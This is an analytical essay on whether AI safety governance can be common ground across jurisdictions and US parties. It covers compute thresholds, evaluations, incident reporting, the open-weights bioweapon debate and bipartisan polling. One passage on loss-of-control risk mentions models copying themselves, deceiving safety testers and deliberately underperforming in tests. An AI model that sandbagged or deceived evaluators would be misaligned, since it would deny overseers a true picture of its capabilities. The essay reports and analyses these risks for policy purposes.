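# AI safety governance as common ground between jurisdictions with different political priorities

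## Safety rules, political priorities and what "common" could mean

AI safety governance consists of the rules and institutions that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. Such harm can come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, from malfunction, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. Politicians began to pay serious attention in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Since then the EU, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that place duties on the developers of these models.

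The same lawmakers disagree about much of the rest of AI policy, including how far to protect privacy, how much to burden companies for the sake of individual rights, and how hard to compete with other countries. Yet *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a handful of duties that recur in both American and European texts. CSIS described them as "an emerging global baseline". This raises the possibility that safety could be the common denominator of AI regulation, a set of duties that jurisdictions accept despite their other differences. How good that idea is depends a good deal on what "safety" and "common" mean.

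### What counts as safety

Many writers use "AI safety" broadly. *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, counts engineered pathogens as a safety issue, but also the unauthorised collection of personal data and hiring software that penalises résumés containing the word "women". From here on, the term covers only severe harm from the most capable models. It excludes privacy, discrimination, copyright and labour rules.

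Many people consider matters such as discrimination and labour conditions more urgent than bioweapons, and leaving them out here doesn't imply otherwise. But the law handles them differently from AI safety. Discrimination law mostly covers decisions that an employer or a bank makes with an AI system, and labour law covers workplaces. Safety rules for the most capable models apply to the developer, often before anyone has decided how the model will be used.

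Politics separates them too. Governments tend to agree that discrimination or speech needs attention and then want opposite things. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he objects to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", on the ground that the law might force models to produce false results. A European legislator would list discrimination among the harms to prevent, whereas the White House listed the anti-discrimination law. (Colorado has since replaced it with a milder law that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).)

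Some rules are hard to classify. As CSIS points out, the EU's rules for the most capable models also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American state bills do not. The narrow definition is therefore closer to the American texts than to the European ones, and any common ground found under it depends partly on that choice. Child safety is also a difficult case, because it has support in both US parties and the harm to a particular child can be grave. It falls outside the definition because the rules mostly concern chatbots and other consumer products.

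### The working vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a model is general-purpose if, roughly, it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of the product it is built into.

Legislators cannot easily write "near the highest capability" into a statute, so they usually use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People often confuse this total with operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns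 from 17 trillion tokens thus takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP.

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that negotiators reached this threshold as a middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26, so it is at least partly a compromise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would start at 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

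Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Cyber capability is closer than training compute to what people worry about, but a developer can estimate its training compute in advance, while nobody outside government can check a secret threshold.

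A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, and how it decides which risks to accept. For example, a developer might commit to withholding a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. Developers usually publish their frameworks, often with redactions. Since each developer writes its own, two developers can meet the same legal duty with quite different ideas of acceptable risk.

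A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or ask it troubleshooting questions that virologists face in the laboratory, and compare its results with those of human experts. The testers may work for the developer, an outside firm, or a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because a better prompt or tools might have drawn the ability out.

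A reportable incident is an event that a developer must legally report to an authority. California uses the term "critical safety incident" and the EU uses "serious incident", and the two terms cover slightly different events. An example is an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model.

### What each jurisdiction wants from AI policy

The US federal government wants to stay ahead of China and sees most regulation as an obstacle to that. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 presents AI as a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. In Executive Order 14365, Trump made it US policy to sustain that dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The administration has been more open to oversight where security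 is concerned. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House, according to CSIS, briefly considered requiring a government review before release. But the June order only lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In September the White House reached an accord with six companies, which CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge. These are the executive's positions, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER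 Act's two sponsors is already rewriting it with more demanding duties.

US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to refer to the same technologies. Trump ordered the change in September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text of the order.

US states want to protect their residents and to keep the power to do so. On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles from a council led by two Democratic and two Republican governors. Maryland's Wes Moore, a Democrat, summed up the agreement as keeping humans in control and protecting workers, consumers and children. The council's name includes "to Secure American AI Dominance", so the governors evidently see no conflict between that goal and protecting people. They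 would leave national and international risks to the federal government and keep state authority over how people use AI in fields that states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposes nearly the same division in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), with catastrophic risk left to the federal government and child safety, deepfakes and fraud left to the states. Under that division, safety in the narrow sense is the federal government's job. But Congress has passed no such law, so for now the binding American rules on severe harm are state rules.

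The EU wants a single market with one set of AI rules, and it wants those rules to protect fundamental rights. Chun and colleagues trace the AI Act's odd structure to these two aims. They say the drafters started with a product-safety law, like those for lifts or toys, and the European Parliament then added a rights agenda. The European Commission also hoped that companies elsewhere would adopt European rules because it was commercially convenient, as many had with data protection. The EU has since shifted towards simplification. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems and reduce paperwork for smaller firms.

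The UK wants growth and a reputation for technical skill in testing. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mainly about data centres, public-sector adoption and domestic AI companies. A month later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In effect, the government adopted the narrow definition for its own purposes. Ministers spoke in 2024 of binding requirements for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any.

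China wants economic development, political control over what AI systems produce, and a larger part in writing global rules. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and devices by 2027. Political control is an older priority. Chun and colleagues describe a central government that requires AI to fit "core socialist values" while provinces and companies compete hard with each other. On global rules, Beijing published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Chinese policy also addresses severe risk, and a national safety framework revised in September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the dangers.

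South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, both supports the industry and imposes safety and transparency duties. The government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

India's pressing concern is access to computing power, models and skills. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as a principle and propose no new AI law for the time being, and the government subsidises computing time for domestic developers. Many other countries of the Global South share this concern. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance that focused on development and the needs of poorer countries. A country with no frontier developer has little to gain from a duty that binds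 only frontier developers, unless the duty prevents harm that would cross its borders, as some plausibly would.

### Three levels of agreement

All the governments described above mention preventing severe harm, but none makes it their first aim. Whether that amounts to common ground depends on how much they share, which can be at three levels. With shared wording, jurisdictions name the same risks and aims. With shared procedure, they require similar steps from developers, such as writing a safety framework or reporting incidents. With mutual reliance, one jurisdiction acts on another's test result, audit or incident report. For example, the EU's AI Office would rely on the United States if it accepted a CAISI evaluation instead of repeating the test.

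Aircraft certification has shared wording, shared procedure and mutual reliance. In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which, among other things, gave them common terms such as the "certificate of airworthiness" that an aircraft must carry on an international flight. Authorities also share a procedure for approving new designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each make the manufacturer prove that the design meets a detailed technical code, and the two codes for large aeroplanes match closely, down to the numbering of many paragraphs. Under a US–EU agreement in force since 2011, the two authorities also rely on each other's work. Once one has certified a design, the other examines selected points and accepts the rest.

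The third level does not follow automatically from the second. China's code for large aeroplanes closely resembles the American one, and in 2022 the Chinese regulator certified the C919, a domestically built airliner. By 2025 neither the FAA nor EASA had accepted that certificate. Reliance can also lapse quickly. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021, after completing its own review. Similar codes could not make up for Europe's weakened confidence in how the Americans had applied their rules.

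The sections on law, evaluation, incidents and cooperation between rivals each report which level governments have reached.

Jurisdictions do not always reach the levels in order, and they can keep a shared procedure after abandoning the shared wording. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute, now called CAISI, and the US standards agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. But GMF notes that the United States stayed in the international network of such institutes, which also has a new name without "safety" in it. CAISI later signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. GMF therefore advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and to avoid calling any of it AI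 safety.

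## The argument that safety can stand outside political competition

GMF's advice to avoid the word "safety" in Washington makes sense only if the Trump administration would accept much of the substance under another name. There is a general argument for expecting this kind of acceptance, both from rival parties and from rival states:

1. Some harms from the most capable models would be bad for every party and every state.
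2. These harms cross borders, so no state can protect itself fully by regulating its own developers.
3. Preventing them takes technical steps, such as testing models and reporting incidents, that people can support whatever their political programme.

The argument's conclusion is that parties and states can agree on these steps, and keep to the agreement, while still disagreeing about the rest of AI policy.

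The premise about borders matters only between states. For two parties in the same country, the argument requires that both want to avoid some of the same harms and that neutral steps can prevent them.

### Theories of agreement without shared aims

Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, distinguished valence issues, on which all voters want the same outcome, from position issues, on which they want different policies. Stokes was responding to Anthony Downs's 1950s model of elections, in which parties compete along a line from left to right and each voter picks the nearest one, and objected that it fits poorly with how voters and politicians behave. On valence issues there are no rival positions to place on the line, and voters simply ask which party they associate with a good or bad state of affairs. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, use the economy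 as an example. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, which makes it a valence issue, but they disagree about whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them, which is a position issue.

Preventing an AI-assisted pandemic looks like a valence issue, since all parties want to prevent one. But parties still compete over valence issues by trying to look more competent than their opponents, and the economy, one such issue, is among the most important in elections. A party could attack its rivals for being careless about AI while sharing the aim of preventing harm, and that might even be good for safety. Stokes's distinction between valence and position issues therefore supports the premise that some harms are bad for everyone, but it leaves open whether the means of preventing them are politically neutral. A moral tone doesn't make something a valence issue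 either, as Stokes counted prohibition and civil liberties as position issues.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can stay stable when its citizens hold opposing religions and philosophies, a disagreement he considered permanent. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines all affirm the same political conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. For example, a Catholic might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs.

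Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an agreement that rests only on the parties' interests. He thought such agreements were fragile because those interests may stop coinciding. If two religious factions tolerate each other only because neither can win, the toleration ends when one of them can.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably be a modus vivendi, since each government fears a catastrophe on its own territory and doesn't need to share the other's values to want to avoid it. Parties within a democracy might agree on more than interests, because nearly every moral doctrine gives some weight to protecting human life. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of constitutional democracies and treated relations between states as a later extension, so his theory gives little direct support to an international pact. It's more useful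 as a warning that such a pact might not last. But agreements based on interests can last for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and it stayed in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, three legislators can all vote for a law that makes developers report the theft of a model, even if one worries about human extinction, another about terrorists, and the third about the lawsuits that would follow if a local company's model caused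 a disaster.

People can also agree on an abstract principle and leave the particulars for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions. Jurisdictions that agree this way on AI get shared wording, whereas agreeing on a particular practice can give them shared procedure.

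Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They thought that researchers concerned with near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with more advanced future systems would influence policymakers more if they cooperated on selected projects, such as regulating military AI or countering disinformation. They considered this kind of agreement suitable when people can't expect to resolve the underlying dispute soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Researchers are an easier case than parties or states because both groups broadly want responsible AI, and neither loses an election or a war if the other gains influence.

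Stix and Maas also warn that participants who haven't worked out why they agree may not know which new question will break the agreement. Settling early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led them all to prefer another. The worst outcome would be agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI development, because it would hide the dispute without producing any action. As a remedy, Stix and Maas propose tying the agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified tests.

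### The international version

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) applies the argument to states. The Mumbai think tank launched the report in Geneva in July 2026 and proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The report's central claim is that governments are already converging on how to handle the worst dangers. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), a note from launch co-host ICT4Peace, lists the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates among the jurisdictions with increasingly complementary approaches.

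The report names four risks, which ICT4Peace describes in more detail:

- Offensive cyber capabilities. AI systems could find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks in several stages. The group is especially worried about AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and support decisions about it, where less time to decide could lead to a catastrophic mistake.
- Biological and chemical weapons. With advanced models, people without expertise can already produce laboratory protocols that approach expert quality.
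- Large-scale manipulation, through coordinated influence campaigns that could damage elections and social trust.
- Irreversible loss of control. The capabilities of concern include copying itself, acquiring resources, deceiving safety testers and improving itself without supervision. The group accepts that such scenarios are uncertain, but points to early signs, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

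All four are hard to contain within one country, so a regulatory failure in one place could harm everyone else.

Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president and the report's principal author, told the launch meeting that countries could agree on a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP for high-risk models, on evaluation before deployment, and on a register of dangerous incidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, another co-host, suggests that developers report incidents within about 72 hours. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the compact would have five parts: an international accord on unacceptable uses, a common protocol for managing risks, an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses, an insurance facility, and a "two-key" rule requiring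 both the developer and an independent overseer to approve the most dangerous scientific models before release.

Countries with no frontier developers could also play a role by setting safety conditions for any AI system sold in their markets, or by using government purchasing to favour systems that meet them. Strategic Foresight Group calls this demand-side governance. It gives a country like Brazil or South Africa some influence over developers abroad without requiring its regulations to match anyone else's.

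The evidence for convergence is more mixed than the headlines suggest. GCSP counts China and the UAE among the countries that have published frontier risk frameworks. But two of the documents it goes on to describe come from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that worked with the consultancy Concordia AI, and from G42, an Emirati company. These are good evidence of what some developers will accept, and weaker evidence of what their governments will require. (GCSP also cites a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, which is closer to a government position.)

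Waslekar said that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment, but the American order of June 2026 leaves it voluntary. The two-key rule would go much further, because it would work as a licence for the models it covers. Washington would therefore have to accept licensing, which it declined to authorize in the same order.

### Where the premises come under strain

The premise that some harms are bad for everyone is most convincing for a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. It's less convincing for cyberattacks and manipulation, because some governments engage in both. GCSP itself reports that threat analysts have documented hostile state actors automating cyberattacks with frontier models. Such a government wants protection from other people's cyberattacks while continuing to launch its own. Governments also disagree about what manipulation is, and one may see propaganda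 in a campaign that another considers public information.

Descriptions of the compact differ on which risks it would cover. ICT4Peace's launch note says the compact's minimum safeguards would aim to prevent two ultimate dangers, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. In GCSP's article, Waslekar wants the mechanisms to focus on all four risks. The shorter list is easier to defend as common ground.

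Because harms cross borders, every state has a reason to want common rules, but also a reason to leave the costs to others. If American testing prevents an epidemic, Brazil is safer without spending anything. A government can sincerely want the harm prevented and still hope that someone else will do the work.

The premise that technical steps are politically neutral has the most problems. People who agree on the goal may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, who should pay to reduce it and who should decide.

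Suppose a rule delays new models by a few months and halves the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 10 million people. If the chance without the rule is 1 in 1,000, the rule prevents an average of 10,000,000 × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) = 5,000 deaths a year. Suppose the delay also slows medical research, which causes 2,000 additional deaths a year. Someone who accepts the 1 in 1,000 estimate will support the rule because it prevents more deaths than it causes. Someone who puts the initial chance at 1 in 10,000 will expect the rule to prevent only 500 deaths a year and will oppose it. These two people place the same value on lives and both want to prevent the pandemic, but they will vote differently because they disagree about a probability that nobody can measure well.

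Strategic Foresight Group responds to such uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on developers. In report passages that Founding Fuel quotes, the group asks whether people should tolerate any risk to the survival of civilization. Setting aside the true probability of catastrophe, it also asks whether anyone can show with confidence that dangerous effects would die out faster than they spread. A government that wants "minimally burdensome" rules would rather put the burden of proof on the regulator. The group concedes that countries perceive the risks differently, depending on how developed and commercialised their AI industries are.

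American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so they would pay for most of the testing, though it would protect everyone. Developers would care just as much about who makes the decisions, and foreign governments would care a great deal too. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Under the two-key rule, an independent overseer could block a company's release, and under the insurance scheme, insurers would demand certain standards before insuring a high-risk system.

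Some of the agreement may also be only about the word "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a boundary object, meaning something that different communities can work on together while each understands it differently. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The blueprint's idea of safety includes protection from discrimination and bias when a system operates normally. SB 1047 mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could meet either standard while failing the other.

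Wang finds this looseness useful because it lets groups collaborate before they agree on a definition. But their differences emerge when someone eventually has to write the rule. They surfaced as early as November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the Bletchley Park summit, asked in a London speech whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened. Wang reads this as a challenge to say whose safety is at stake, a question that is easy to skip when people talk about risks to humanity.

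Calling a policy technical can also hide a political choice. Wang's example is American export controls on advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China. People who see AI as a new cold war can present the controls as a safety measure because they limit who can build frontier systems. But the controls might increase the risk of catastrophe as much as they reduce it, by worsening relations with China, and the safety framing makes that trade-off easy to miss. A more ordinary example is a compute threshold, which looks like a matter for engineers even though lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP changes which companies must comply.

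### Narrow harms and procedural duties

The main reply to these objections is to keep the list of harms short and the duties procedural. According to GCSP, Strategic Foresight Group wants any common threshold to apply only to its four extreme risks, so that it doesn't become a licence for sweeping global regulation. A short list reduces the confusion about what "safety" means, because governments with very different definitions can still agree that a nerve agent is a threat to it. Leaving discrimination off the list is still a political choice, but a government that accepts the list can deal with discrimination in a separate law, so it gives up fairly little by agreeing.

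A procedural duty requires a developer to do something, such as test for a danger or report an incident, without settling how much danger is acceptable. In the pandemic example, people who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10,000 can both support a test, since the result may bring their estimates closer together. This is much the same approach as Sunstein's move to particulars and Stix and Maas's insistence on concrete measures. The cost is also likely to be modest for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, although a delay could hurt it more than the cost of the testing itself.

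GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate a safety agreement. It points out that states have recently agreed on a UN cybercrime convention and an ocean conservation treaty. In Rawls's terms, this defends a modus vivendi, and it seems reasonable within limits. Governments can exchange warnings without trusting each other's motives, but they should expect the agreement to weaken if one of them decides it can avoid the harm alone or would gain more by racing ahead.

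The argument depends mostly on the claim that the necessary steps are politically neutral. Few people doubt that an engineered pandemic would be terrible or that it would spread, and if neutral steps were enough to prevent one, agreement would be fairly easy. The claim is plausible for duties that produce information, but much less so for rules that determine whether a company may release a model. Procedural duties attract wide support partly because they don't restrict release. Under purely procedural rules, a developer could test a model, find that it helps novices make a weapon, report this to the government and release the model anyway.

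### An example: bioweapons and open model weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and retrain the model. Suppose a test finds that a new model gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and a legislator proposes to ban publishing its weights.

Supporters of the ban would stress that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the company can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and fix faults after release. Once the weights are public, users can often remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and nobody can recall the copies, which cross borders easily. Strategic Foresight Group cites open-weight releases as one reason regulation in the developer's own country isn't enough.

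Opponents would point to the benefits the ban would remove. Universities and small companies use open weights because they can study and adapt a model without the developer's permission. Governments without a frontier developer may see open models as their best chance of not depending on foreign companies, which matters to India and others whose main concern is access. The White House's *AI Action Plan* supports open models, partly to encourage other countries to build on American ones. Opponents might also say that a novice could get much of the same help from textbooks or from an open model published in another country, in which case the ban would remove these benefits while adding little safety.

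Everyone in this dispute opposes bioweapons, but they disagree about how much additional help in making them is too much, whether preventing that help justifies the loss to research, and whether a government should be able to veto publication. Stix and Maas thought norms for publishing AI research were a promising subject for agreement, because some researchers worry about misuse today and others about the open development of advanced systems later. But the agreement they sketch is about taking more precaution and reflecting on possible misuse, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which weights to keep private.

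Many people on both sides could probably accept a requirement that developers test models for biological risks before publishing the weights, and give the government the results. The two sides could agree on more if developers learned to build safeguards that survive retraining, or to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model without making it much less useful, because publishing weights would then be less risky. Without such methods, legislators still have to decide what happens when a model fails the test, and their decision will disappoint one side.

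## Whether AI safety has stayed out of party politics

If preventing severe harm from AI is a valence issue, Democrats and Republicans should want much the same protection and argue about who can provide it. American voters in both parties want fairly similar things, at least when pollsters ask about safety in general terms. Their politicians have fought over how much to demand of developers and whether states may regulate them, but many of those fights were within a party.

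### What voters want

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 51%, while among Republicans it had fallen by 9 points since 2023.

Polls from 2026 ask more directly about regulation:

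- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a national panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.
- The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked likely voters in Georgia whether the US government should do more to regulate AI, as opposed to companies regulating themselves.
- Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll that asked which should come first in regulation, protecting the public interest or promoting innovation.
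- *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters, asked people whether they prioritise safety or innovation, and what they thought of the president's AI policy.
- Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) gives results for one closely fought congressional district, from a University of Maryland survey of 28 such districts.

| Position | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
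| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 5,023 adults, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| New AI programs should pass a government test before release | One Colorado district, 2026 | 80% | 84% | Colorado Politics |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| Safety comes before innovation | 1,007 likely voters, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
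| Government should do more, not leave it to companies | 1,000 likely Georgia voters, October 2026 | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 1,007 likely voters, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

Differences of 6 or 7 points could be partly sampling error, since each party makes up only part of a sample. The gaps of around 20 points in the Annenberg and Georgia polls are too large to be explained by sampling error. Both polls had questions about government's role, and many Republicans are wary of government regulation in general. But few Republicans want less regulation of AI. In the Annenberg poll, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought the government had done too much, while 31% of Republicans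 and 12% of Democrats thought it had done about the right amount.

The Colorado result is striking because a compulsory government test would go further than any American law on frontier models, but the sample was small. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports between 400 and 592 respondents in each district. The Maryland researchers also explain an issue before they ask about it. The questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which runs these surveys, told people about concerns that bad actors might use AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons. Reading that probably makes people more supportive of a test, but they may also be judging the proposal itself rather than guessing which party it belongs to.

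Most of these questions are about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of support for safety in the narrow sense. People who want more regulation may have other concerns in mind. The Annenberg respondents, for example, were most pessimistic about AI's effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press–NORC poll with the question closest to the narrow sense. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In a 2025 poll reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

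Voters agree less about what to give up for safety. In the AP–NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and Republicans cared more about competing with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

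The parties also differ over working with foreign governments. Six in ten Democrats in the Fox poll wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than trusted the United States, but only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. An American president who proposed relying on European test results would therefore face a partisan divide that a purely domestic testing rule might avoid.

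### Whether voters follow their parties

Neither party has become the obvious one to trust on AI. In the AP–NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on it, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. A March 2026 NBC News poll found that a third of registered voters considered both parties inadequate on AI policy (The Washington Times, 2026).

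This could change if voters started taking cues from politicians. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research predicting that people will apply their party's existing views on unions, corporations and markets to AI, and adopt the positions of its leaders. An experiment could test whether people follow their leaders by telling some participants, but not others, where party leaders stand on a safety rule before asking their opinion. Nobody seems to have published one on rules for frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, instead asked some participants to reflect on their economic identity, to see whether this changed which policies they supported.

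Without such an experiment, the evidence is indirect and mixed. In the Annenberg poll, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% in early 2026 to 58% in the summer. That rise may be noise, but it isn't a move towards the position of a president who favours light regulation. Attitudes to companies look more partisan. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic had a gap of just 1 point, despite its public quarrel with the administration.

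### Votes in the states

American legislators cooperated on AI before it attracted much attention. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 by surveying 129 legislators and following bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of those invited answered the survey, so the case studies probably deserve more weight. The study found broad support from both parties, even for some regulation. One reason was that AI was not yet firmly associated with any political issue, so sponsors could choose how to present their bills. For instance, a sponsor could present a rule on insurance algorithms as ordinary insurance regulation and avoid an argument about racial justice.

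Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can make an issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. Cooperation grew harder after 2022 as lobbyists became better organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. This fits the earlier suspicion that people agree more easily on procedural duties than on restrictions.

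Three states, California, New York and Illinois, later passed laws on frontier models. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three and could have passed the laws without any Republican votes, so their passage is weak evidence of support across parties.

New York's roll call on the RAISE Act in June 2025 is more informative. The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, with 21 Republicans in favour and one Democrat opposed. In the Assembly, Democrats supported it 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22, so the disagreement was almost entirely among Assembly Republicans. New York may be unusual, and checking that would require a party breakdown of the votes on California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

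The version that New York legislators approved, with votes from Republican senators, was also stricter than the eventual law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, would not accept that version and signed the act in December on condition that it be amended. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *The new frontier*, the amendment brought New York's rules close to California's.

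Something similar had happened in California, where Democrats were on both sides. Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and Democratic governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong objections from industry. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's much lighter replacement. CSIS notes that legislators had added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it. Illinois kept a similar requirement in its bill, which Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed in July 2026.

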